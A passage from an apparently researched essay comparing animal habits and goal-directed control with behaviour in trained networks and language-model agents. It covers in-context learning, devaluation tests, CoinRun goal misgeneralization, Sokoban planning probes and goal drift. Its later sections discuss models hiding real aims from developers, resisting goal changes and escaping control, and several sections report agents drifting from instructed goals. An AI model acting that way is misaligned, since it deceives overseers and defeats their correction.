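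This kind of fading may not require competition between parts of a network. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied a kernel machine, a simpler learner whose features are fixed in advance and that can't develop specialised circuits. It had to infer a linear rule from examples, after training on only a limited set of rules. The best strategy for the training data is to assume that every prompt uses one of those rules, just as a Bayes-optimal learner gives no weight to tasks outside its family.

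With more data, the kernel machine first learned the average of the training rules, then a method that also worked for new rules, and finally memorised the training set. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the general method is a simpler version of the memorising one, and that the learner passes through it on the way to memorising. In related experiments on transformers, they delayed memorisation without adding rules by making the set of rules more like a sample from a normal distribution. With enough variety, a network may not memorise at all during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on many different random processes skipped memorisation and learned to infer each process from its sequence.

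### Stability and reliable cues

Chan and colleagues' results resemble what biologists expect of plasticity. The water flea *Daphnia*, for example, grows a helmet and tail spine if it detects chemicals released by predators, while a flea with the same genes grows neither in safe water. Selection should favour this flexibility where conditions change and a reliable cue shows what they currently are. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) used two tasks to vary separately how much conditions changed and how reliable the cue was.

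In the sinusoid task, the prompt contains ten points from a wave, A sin(x + φ), and the network predicts the wave's height at another x. The wave changes between training steps according to

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ

where θ stands for the height A and position φ, and θ̃ is a fresh random draw of both. The stability parameter α runs from 0, where each wave is unrelated to the last, to 1, where the wave never changes. To make the cues less reliable, the researchers added noise with variance σ², from 0 to 1.5, to the ten points.

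In the Omniglot task, each of the 1,623 characters has a label of 0 or 1. The prompt contains two labelled drawings, one of which shows the same character as the drawing to be labelled. Each label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ, which ranges from 0.5, where the labels are useless, to 1. After each training step, each character keeps its label with probability γ, and stability is defined as α = 2γ − 1. When α is 0.95, a label lasts 40 steps on average.

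Ku and colleagues trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps each. They tested every combination of eleven levels of stability and twelve levels of cue reliability in both tasks, and also tried nine sizes of character set. They trained each of these 273 set-ups from three random starting points, for a total of 819 training runs.

To find out which strategy a network used, they gave it a prompt from an unrelated task, so that the prompt and the training task called for different answers. They measured the network's error against each answer and calculated a preference score:

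S = E(weights) / (E(context) + E(weights))

E(context) is the error against the answer that fits the prompt, and E(weights) is the error against the answer that fits the current training task. If E(context) is 0.1 and E(weights) is 0.9, S is 0.9 and the network is mostly using the context. A score near 0 means the network relies on stored answers. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, because a network that had learned neither strategy might be equally wrong by both measures.

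As α approached 1, the networks in both tasks generally shifted sharply towards stored answers. (One of the paper's headings states the reverse, but the text and graphs support this description.) In changeable environments, networks used the context if the cues were reliable. In the Omniglot task, cue reliability mattered most at any α below about 0.95.

The Omniglot result is cleaner evidence about stability than the sinusoid result. In the sinusoid task, the formula averages new draws with old ones, so a higher α also makes the waves more alike. At an α of 0.8, their heights and positions eventually vary only a third as much as at an α of 0. A network could then do fairly well by storing an average wave, even though the wave is still changing. In the Omniglot task, the labels remain evenly split between 0 and 1 however stable they are.

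### Which strategy comes first

When the Omniglot labels never changed, networks began by using the context and later relied more on stored labels, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments. In the sinusoid task at an α of 0.8, networks instead began with a stored wave and later learned to use the prompt, especially if the points contained little noise.

Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each strategy is to learn. In the sinusoid task, storing one wave is easier than learning the complicated calculation that works out a wave from ten points. In the Omniglot task, copying a label from a matching character is easier than memorising 1,623 labels. To measure difficulty, they trained networks in conditions that strongly favoured one strategy and added up the loss over all 50,000 steps. The total was lower for in-context learning in the Omniglot task and for in-weights learning in the sinusoid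 task, which matches the order in which the strategies appeared.

This measure nearly restates the result, since a strategy that training finds early will usually have a low total loss. A more convincing experiment changed the difficulty directly by reducing the number of characters. Seeing all 1,623 characters at least once takes about 13,000 random draws on average, but for 100 characters it takes only about 520. With 1,623 characters, an α of 0.999 and a ρ of 0.95, networks preferred the context from early on. When the researchers reduced the set to 100 characters, the networks relied on stored labels at first, scoring below 0.2, and only later switched to the context.

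The later switch may also be partly due to the learning rate, which Ku and colleagues gradually lowered during training. At an α of 0.999, a label still changes every 2,000 steps on average. Towards the end of training, the weights would have adjusted more slowly to each change, making stored labels less useful.

### Genetic assimilation

Ku and colleagues compare the loss of in-context learning to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed a cue comes to develop without it. In 1953, the biologist Conrad Waddington reported exposing fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some to develop wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from those flies, and after generations of this selection, some flies developed such wings without any heat.

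This can happen without the flies inheriting any effect of the heat. Suppose a fly develops the trait if its score reaches 10, its genes contribute between 3 and 7, and heat adds 4. Only heated flies whose genes contribute at least 6 will show the trait, so heating reveals which flies are already closest to developing it. Breeding from these flies makes the genes behind high scores more common and brings them together in the same flies, until some reach 10 without heat.

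Similarly, if a character always has the same label, training can store the label in the network's weights until the network no longer needs it in the prompt. The comparison is about what the two processes achieve, and Ku and colleagues don't claim that they share a mechanism. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer networks, the hybrid strategy still needed the label in the prompt, so assimilation was incomplete.

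Biologists also expect selection to remove plasticity in a stable environment, because maintaining it uses resources. But when cues were perfect (ρ = 1), the Omniglot networks still relied much more on the context than on memorised labels, even when labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may take a transformer almost no resources to maintain, or that memorising the labels was too difficult.

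Ku and colleagues may also not have trained their networks for long enough to see in-context learning fade. In 2023, Singh and colleagues also used fixed labels and perfect cues, and in-context learning eventually faded. Ku and colleagues' networks saw 6.4 million sequences, while the transition in Singh and colleagues' two-layer networks took from about 3 million to 20 million. The studies used different tasks and learning rates, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Ku and colleagues' optimiser also normally includes a penalty on large weights, which had helped to preserve in-context learning in the earlier experiments.

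### How this compares with overtraining in rats

Long training can make both rats and networks less sensitive to current information. An overtrained rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, and a network that has lost in-context learning may give a character its old label when the prompt shows a new one. But these transformers only classify drawings or predict numbers. They don't value one label more than another, so an experimenter has no outcome to devalue. Swapping the labels in a prompt is more like the experiments in which people had to press a different key for a familiar image.

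Goal-directed control in rats is also easier to restore than in-context learning in transformers. When Bouton's rats were moved to a new chamber, a habitual press became goal-directed again. Singh and colleagues' transformers did not recover in-context learning when given unfamiliar combinations of characters and labels, because that was the test on which their performance had declined. The two-layer networks kept a second layer that could support in-context learning, but they needed further training to use it that way.

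Longer training can also increase a network's use of current information. In the sinusoid task, networks trained for longer relied more on the prompt, much as Garr and colleagues' rats appeared to become more goal-directed with practice on ratio schedules.

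## Do trained networks act for outcomes or repeat what was rewarded?

A devaluation test needs a network that acts to earn a reward the experimenter can devalue. A network that labels drawings earns no such reward. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe how a devaluation test could work, but they didn't run it. They want to know whether compulsive behaviour in people comes from weak goal-directed control or strong habit, but the design would suit any agent that learns from reward.

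In one proposed experiment, the experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, so any difference between the two must come from the extra training. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless in a separate phase and tests both copies on the original task without feedback.

Suppose an agent presses a left lever for red tokens and a right lever for blue ones, and each token is worth a point. The experimenter then removes the levers and scatters tokens on the floor, where collecting a red one now loses the agent a point. When the levers return but produce no tokens, an agent that acts for outcomes should favour the right lever from its first press. As in the animal experiments, the experimenter should also offer the agent both tokens directly, to confirm that it now avoids red ones, and compare it with a copy that collected the same tokens at their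 old value.

The agent must also be able to use at the levers what it learned on the floor. A network with frozen weights and no memory can't learn that red tokens have become bad, so it would fail the test whether it had been pressing for the tokens or repeating what was rewarded. If the experimenter lets the weights change during the floor phase, a model-free network may learn to avoid red tokens without becoming less likely to press the left lever. A recurrent network could keep the information in its internal activity, and a language model could keep it in its prompt.

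Passing the test would not prove that the agent plans. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), the early devaluation results in animals also fit a successor representation, a stored record of which situations tend to follow each action. An agent with such a record can value a press by

V(press) = Σ M(press, s) × R(s)

where M(press, s) is how often it expects to reach situation s after a press and R(s) is what s is worth now. If half of its presses lead to a red token, and the token's worth falls from 1 to −1, V falls from 0.5 to −0.5 at once, without any search through future steps. This agent would be goal-directed in the sense used for rats. But suppose that pressing still opened the same door and the door now led to a different token. The agent would usually have to go through the whole sequence again to correct M, whereas a planner could work out the consequence after seeing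 only the new room.

### Telling a model that an outcome is worthless

The experimenter could tell a language model in the prompt that red tokens no longer count. Schulz and Scheuber's design allows this, but this method gives weaker evidence. A model's training text contains many descriptions of people who lose interest in something and of people who carry on out of habit, so the model could produce either pattern by continuing a familiar kind of text.

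Schulz and Scheuber reexamined an earlier study in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read stories of traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a person who had read those texts would score, and the models predicted both the direction and the size of the changes. The original result therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in a state like anxiety or only gave the answers that such stories make likely.

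If red tokens start to lose the agent points without any announcement, nothing in the input describes how to respond. Even then, long training might have the same effect as a description of long training. Schulz and Scheuber propose checking this with a "told copy", which reads the trained agent's history but gets none of the training itself. If the told copy also keeps pressing for red tokens, the trained agent's pressing doesn't show that practice produced a habit. The comparison works only if the told copy can use such a description on some other task.

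The most informative test would change the network rather than its input. If habit makes the agent insensitive to the tokens' value, the insensitivity should appear only after long training, and the network should still encode which lever earns red tokens. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should make the agent's pressing depend on the tokens' value again, as disabling habit circuits did in rats. If the agent never properly learned what the levers do, it should be insensitive after brief training too, and silencing the pathway shouldn't change that. The test requires a network in which researchers can tell this pathway apart from the one that uses the tokens' value.

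*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) varied how much training an artificial agent received before an omission test, which is similar to devaluation. The agent first had between 100 and 2,000 trials in which a "lever press" gave a reward of 1 half the time and "leisure" always gave 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing gave no reward, while leisure gave 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability. The average reward for pressing fell from 0.5 to 0, and the average for leisure rose from 0.1 to 0.6. The researchers then measured how likely the agent was to press. Because the agent had received feedback on all 750 trials, a high rate of pressing would show slow relearning, which can have causes other than habit.

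### Running to the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin gave a reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and still ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

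Success rates can hide this behaviour. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because a player crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. The small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agents as pursuing the wrong goal, but the agents could also have been acting out of habit. A network might learn to move right and jump when something is in the way, without representing the end of the level. The researchers' formal definition doesn't rule this out. It counts behaviour as goal-directed if an agent optimising some reward would be more likely to produce it than a system following a fixed rule. An overtrained rat that presses a lever for spoiled food could meet this definition, because it behaves much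 like an animal that wants to press levers.

One useful test would be a level where the only route to the right-hand end starts with a long walk to the left. An agent that had only learned to move right would get stuck. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment with mazes. They trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agents still went to that corner, which often takes detours. The agents had therefore learned more than a direction, though they might have chosen each turn by a stored response to the look of the maze.

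Devaluing the end of the level would test whether the agent goes right out of habit or because its goal is to reach that place. The experimenter would first penalize the agent for arriving there in a separate phase, then see whether it still set off to the right. The CoinRun agents had no memory from one moment to the next, so a fair test would require a different architecture.

One finding weakly suggests that these agents were not choosing moves by their outcomes. During training, one part of such an agent, the actor, picks the moves, and another part, the critic, estimates how much reward is coming. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move in a direction, whereas the critic had learned to associate reward with a location. If the actor had been choosing moves for the value of where they led, we would expect it to agree with the critic.

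The agents were much more likely to go for the coin if its position had been random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to seek the coin anywhere after training with it spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level. In the mazes, by contrast, agents kept using location until the cheese had varied over quite a large area. These results fit the view that the environment determines what a network learns, since the position of the reward had stopped being a reliable cue. They don't show that the improved agents want coins, because the sight of a coin could trigger an approach just as the right-hand side of the screen had triggered a run.

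Preferences learned in training can also outlast the rewards that produced them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents had coherent preferences among objects outside their training and tended to pursue those that shared certain features with their original goal. When a second stage of training rewarded something else, the agents still valued features from the first stage. Because the second stage made those features irrelevant to reward but not undesirable, it was not a devaluation test and does not show that the agents ignored an object's current value.

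### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Each level had four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and the network did three rounds of computation before each move. Networks of this kind play better when given extra time to compute, which suggests planning, but elaborate heuristics could also explain the improvement.

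Bush and colleagues counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted because of those plans.

To look for plans, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers used to detect particular information in a network's activity. One probe used the activity for a single square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board.

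Combined, the predictions for all the squares formed paths from boxes to targets, and the researchers could watch these paths change as the network computed. In one example, the network extended a direct route, abandoned it when it turned out to be blocked, and built a longer one. It searched forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, developing several parts of the plan at once.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activity that represented the plan, and could make the agent form and carry out plans the researchers had chosen. During training, the agent began to form internal plans at about the same time as it became able to benefit from extra computation.

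This is much better evidence of planning than the two-step task can give, and it goes beyond the world-model theorem, which doesn't establish whether an agent plans. But it comes from one network and one game. The network's internal layout also matched the board square by square, which may have made plans easier to learn and find. The Sokoban network has the information that goal-directed action requires, but the experiment didn't change the value of getting boxes onto targets, so it doesn't show whether the network would stop planning routes for boxes if the targets became worthless.

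### Language models with a goal in the prompt

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in the prompt, so an experimenter can change the goal without retraining. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to find its way through grids written as text. On the smallest grids, seven squares wide, 97.3 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on particular layouts.

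The researchers then added a key, which was sometimes useless.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key opens a door on the only route | 100% | 100% |
| Key, but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

In the grid without a door, three-quarters of the model's mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's training text associates keys with progress in games. If so, the key prompted a response that was useless in this task, rather like a habit. But the effect was limited. The model left the key alone in 83 per cent of those runs. Where it favoured the route with the key, that route was no longer than the other, and the difference in success was only about four percentage points.

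Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. The model's moves were the best available on this map 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the map. The researchers take this to mean that many errors came from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, though, because two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal.

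Another probe looked for plans in the model's activity before it reasoned in text. It predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for guessing, so the plans were present in some form, but only weakly. The researchers could change the model's moves only by altering its activity in every layer at once, so the evidence that it acts on these maps and plans is much weaker than for the Sokoban player.

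### Using an ability only when it is the whole task

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the score

GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

where the achievable result is what the model would get if it performed each part of the task as well as it does when that part is the whole task.

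In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement is typically wrong by about 10 per cent, so measuring several times helps. A tower of two random blocks is 15 centimetres tall on average. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model measures well enough on its own to reach 17.4 centimetres but builds a tower of 16.2. It has gained 1.2 of the 2.4 centimetres it could have gained over the random average, so its score is 0.5.

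The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities, and all took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building instead. Two of its readings differed by only 0.12 centimetres, far less than the likely error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

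A low score is not a sign of habit in the sense used for rats. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring could be pursuing that second goal. A high score is also compatible with habit, because a well-practised routine can use all of a model's abilities. The models tested are old by now, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which tended to invent the environment's replies.

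### Switching goals after long repetition

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to overtraining in a language model's prompt. Models managed a simulated share portfolio. The prompt gave them the goal of keeping emissions low but told them to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a target. The researchers varied the length of this profit phase, up to 64 steps, and then observed the models for ten more.

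The first drift score measured how far each model's low-emission investments fell short of those in a comparison run that had pursued low emissions from the start. If the comparison run put 80 per cent of its available money into low-emission shares and the run that switched to this goal later put in only 60 per cent, the score was 0.2. A second score measured the model's failure to sell its old high-emission shares.

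All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs, and was only slightly slow to sell even in the hardest condition. The models failed to sell more often than they bought the wrong shares, so old behavior persisted most where continuing it required no action.

The models' weights never changed, so repetition must have worked through the prompt. Arike and colleagues first replaced the initial phase with a single meaningless token, repeated to the same length. This mostly caused much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main reason for the drift. They then replaced the model's own earlier replies with a nonsense sentence, and drift increased with the number of these replies. Models may therefore tend to continue whatever they have been doing, much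 as Miller and colleagues propose for habits that grow through repetition alone. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.

At the end of some runs, the researchers asked the models what their goal was. GPT-4o mini usually gave one that matched the profit goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. A model that states a profit goal and buys profitable shares may be pursuing a changed goal rather than repeating its past actions. A devaluation test could check this. If the experimenter made profit worthless and the model kept buying the same shares, habit would become the better explanation.

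### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its route is consistent with all three goals. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a measure that compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering.

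Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a network solves the problem, because networks can pursue the same goal through quite different internal states. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

This makes it much harder to find a general sign of goal-directedness. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for one in the language model Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned some copies using the error on a single random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others using the error on every token. They treated the first kind of training as similar to learning from rare, distant rewards, which should favour looking ahead. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity learned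 to tell the two kinds apart, and it still worked on copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. But it may only have detected how much feedback the copies had received.

In the Sokoban experiment, Bush and colleagues worked out how one network represented its plans and confirmed it by changing those plans. They didn't need a sign of planning that all networks share. Similarly, a devaluation test measures only whether a particular action declines when a particular outcome loses its value, so researchers can agree on the result even if they disagree about whether the system really has goals.

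Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the mouse still applies to choosing which outcome to devalue. If an experimenter made the coin in CoinRun worthless, the agent would still run to the right as before, and the experimenter might conclude that it was acting out of habit. But if the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, only devaluing the end could reveal that.

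## How closely machine learning resembles the biological cases

Training a network's weights partly resembles both a rat's practice and natural selection. It changes one system a little at a time according to results, as practice does. It also starts with a network that can do nothing useful and may end with one that can learn for itself, much as selection produced animals that can learn.

If training a model's weights is like an animal's practice, long training on one task should tend to produce habits. If it is like natural selection, it could produce an instinct such as the squirrel's hoarding or a learner such as Mery and Kawecki's flies, depending on how the tasks vary.

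### Practice or selection

Natural selection in effect gives each animal a single score, the number of its surviving offspring, which reflects everything the animal did but doesn't show which gene or action helped. Gradient descent instead calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would have improved the result on the latest examples. *Why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent*, a forum post, argues that this puts much less pressure on networks to develop general abilities, because the change calculated from each example is an improvement for that example alone.

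In practice, each update averages the changes computed from a batch of examples. If one example would raise a weight by 0.3 and another would lower it by 0.3, the two cancel out, while a change that helps both is kept. The post also mentions a technique that discards changes that conflict across examples, which should favour general solutions further.

In a 2025 essay that MarketNews reposted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, "our crappy evolution". A network has billions of parameters to set, and text provides enough information to give it a reasonable starting point for reinforcement learning. In this comparison, pretraining corresponds to natural selection, and reinforcement learning to an animal's own experience.

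Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly describes the brain as the product of nested optimisation loops, with evolution as the outermost. In a language model, in-context learning is a loop nested inside weight training.

Both comparisons can therefore apply to the same model. Months of training on one kind of task might store a routine in its weights, while the variety of its other tasks makes it better at learning from a prompt. If we compare training the weights to natural selection, a conversation corresponds to a rat's lifetime. The repetition that could produce a habit then happens within the conversation, as in Arike and colleagues' share-trading experiment.

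### Is human evolution evidence about AI?

The comparison with natural selection is best known from an argument about sudden change in AI. Our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for millions of years. Then, quickly by evolutionary standards, humans developed science and technology and took up aims that had little to do with reproduction. Some writers expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which training produces an inner learner that improves far faster than training can improve it, and methods for controlling its goals stop working.

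Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans changed suddenly because culture let them pass on some of what they had learned, and that this reason doesn't apply to AI. Without culture, an animal passes on only its genes, and what it learned is lost when it dies. A brain that updates itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.26 billion updates for every step of selection. If culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of that learning, the next generation would inherit the equivalent of about 126,000 updates, so Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

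Songbirds and some other animals also learn from their elders, so humans differ only in degree. But Pope's main point is that AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, and the weights keep what the model learns. Developers don't run a billion steps of inner learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the outer loop.

Meta-reinforcement learning comes closer to the arrangement Pope describes, because it clears the network's activity after each task. But Wang and colleagues' bandit networks had only 100 presses per task. Pope also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which prepares a network to learn new tasks quickly and used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation.

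*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that an event can still be evidence after we understand its cause. If humans had taken millions of years to build a civilisation and had consciously tried to spread their genes, that would surely have affected what we expect from AI, so what actually happened should affect it too. The response also considers Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human case too strict, because the inner learner would only need enough more optimisation than the outer loop to escape effective control, not billions of times more.

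If a car explodes, owners of the same model have reason to think theirs might too, until they learn that someone had put a bomb in it. Pope uses a similar example, a company that fits landmines as hubcaps. By the same reasoning, human evolution stops being evidence about a sudden jump in AI only if Pope's explanation accounts for the whole human jump and AI lacks anything similar.

The response argues that AI does have something similar. AI systems that help develop their successors would be doing much the same thing as humans who work out how to teach other humans. Pope accepts that this could greatly speed up AI progress, but he expects a smaller jump than the one in human history, because it wouldn't suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster than any before it.

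Pope also argues that an animal's lifetime of learning is a better guide to AI training than its evolution. Pope counts ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, because people who grow up today learn from today's food, rather than learning in a prehistoric environment and then moving to a modern city. On this view, the human taste for sugar is not an example of a goal that served its purpose in training and then failed in a new environment, though it is commonly used as one.

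On this account, evolution supplied the reward for sweetness, and each individual learns from that reward during its lifetime. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer choosing a poor reward, which the model then learns to exploit. According to the response, this isn't reassuring, because an AI system's goals would then depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing.

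Pope's demand for a shared mechanism also applies to comparisons between machine learning and learning within an animal's lifetime. Researchers can restore a rat's goal-directed control by disabling particular parts of its brain, which suggests that habits and goals depend on separate systems. Unless reinforcement learning divides a transformer in a similar way, we can use experiments on overtrained rats to decide what to test in networks, but not to predict the results.

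### Breeding and blind selection

Selection also acts on whole AI systems, since companies release some models, abandon others and build on what worked. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this process meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants do better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, Hendrycks expects it to favour AI systems that protect themselves and seek power.

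Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets the same conditions but has produced many meek, obedient dogs. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from reproducing. The result depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. When Boudry and Friederich wrote the paper, people decided which AI systems to develop and release.

They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. They also warn that a domesticated system may not be safe, since people breed some dogs to be vicious and an army might want lethal machines.

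Breeders can control selection without understanding what it changes inside the plant or animal. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers, because developers don't know what structures their training creates. Boudry and Friederich accept that networks are hard to understand, but point out that breeders once knew nothing about DNA. Breeders sometimes got bad results, such as poisonous potato varieties, but their ignorance didn't make them select for selfishness.

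Controlling what gets selected doesn't determine whether the selected behaviour is a plan or an instinct. A breeder who keeps the most obedient dogs can't tell from obedience alone whether the dogs expect a reward or simply respond to the command. Unlike natural selection, AI developers could add a devaluation test to their selection criteria, but repeated selection might then produce models that pass that test without being more flexible elsewhere.

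Directed selection could also fail if a model understood what its developers were selecting for and hid its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a model would already have to be selfish, so its deception wouldn't explain where the selfishness came from. But a planner might hide its aims without being selfish, so that it could still achieve them. Similarly, Turner's imagined robot would resist a change to its goals because the change would leave rubbish uncollected.

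That possibility comes from instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich exclude from their argument. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), also distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, while Boudry thinks this is further away. The systems that survived wouldn't necessarily plan. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without predicting anything, and programs that were merely hard to delete could spread in the same way.

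### Which kinds of training produce agents

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. In supervised learning, the network produces an output for each input and is then given the correct one. AlexNet, for example, learned to label photographs this way, and its labels had no effect on which photograph came next. In reinforcement learning, an action affects what the system encounters next, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be worth taking.

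Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, a model-free method that adjusts the stored value of an action in proportion to the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door, and going through the door brings a pellet worth 1. All stored values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error.

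| Attempt | Value of pressing afterwards | Value of going through the door afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

On the second attempt, the error for pressing is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of pressing rises by half of that, to 0.225. It rises because what follows pressing already has a value of 0.5. AlexNet's training error had no term for the next input.

Butlin counts a system as an agent if it learned to produce its outputs because they contribute to good results over a whole episode. It remains an agent even if its developers later freeze its weights. A network trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's behaviour is not an agent, because its own learning took no account of the consequences of actions.

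Butlin explicitly separates this definition from the distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. Under this definition, a Q-learner is an agent even if it keeps pressing for a pellet that has lost its value.

| | An agent by Butlin's definition | Not an agent by Butlin's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Responds at once to a change in an outcome's recorded value | A program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it | A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied |
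| Needs new experience or retraining first | A Q-learner | A network that copies a Q-learner |

A network that has only learned to predict text is not an agent by this definition either. During pretraining, its predictions don't affect which passage it sees next. When people use the network to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it never learned to choose words for their effect on that input.

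Training on human ratings is harder to classify. If we treat a whole reply as one action, the task resembles a bandit problem, because the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Butlin doesn't generally count systems that solve bandit problems as agents. If we treat each word as an action, every word changes the model's next input, and the final rating affects how likely the model is to produce the same sequence again. This is similar to Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. That method learns from the total reward that follows each action.

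Karpathy's 2025 essay notes that leading laboratories now widely use reinforcement learning after pretraining, so many current models may be agents in Butlin's sense. We can't predict how they will behave from that alone, because a perfect copy of an agent would pass and fail the same tests and could do the same damage, although Butlin wouldn't call it an agent.

### Five kinds of training compared

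Rats tend to stay goal-directed when reward clearly depends on what they do, when reward remains uncertain, and when different actions earn different foods. The table compares methods of training models on these features and on others that matter in theories of habit and learning. In training on human preferences, people rate a model's replies, or a second model predicts their ratings. Checkable problems include mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can test. In long tool-using tasks, a model may search the web, edit files and run programs.

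"Developer's choice" marks a feature that the method leaves open, so the answer depends on how a particular model was trained.

| Feature | Next-token pretraining | Human preferences | Checkable problems | Long tool-using tasks | Meta-reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome depends on action | No | Yes, for the rating | Yes, for the score | Yes, and actions also change later inputs | Yes |
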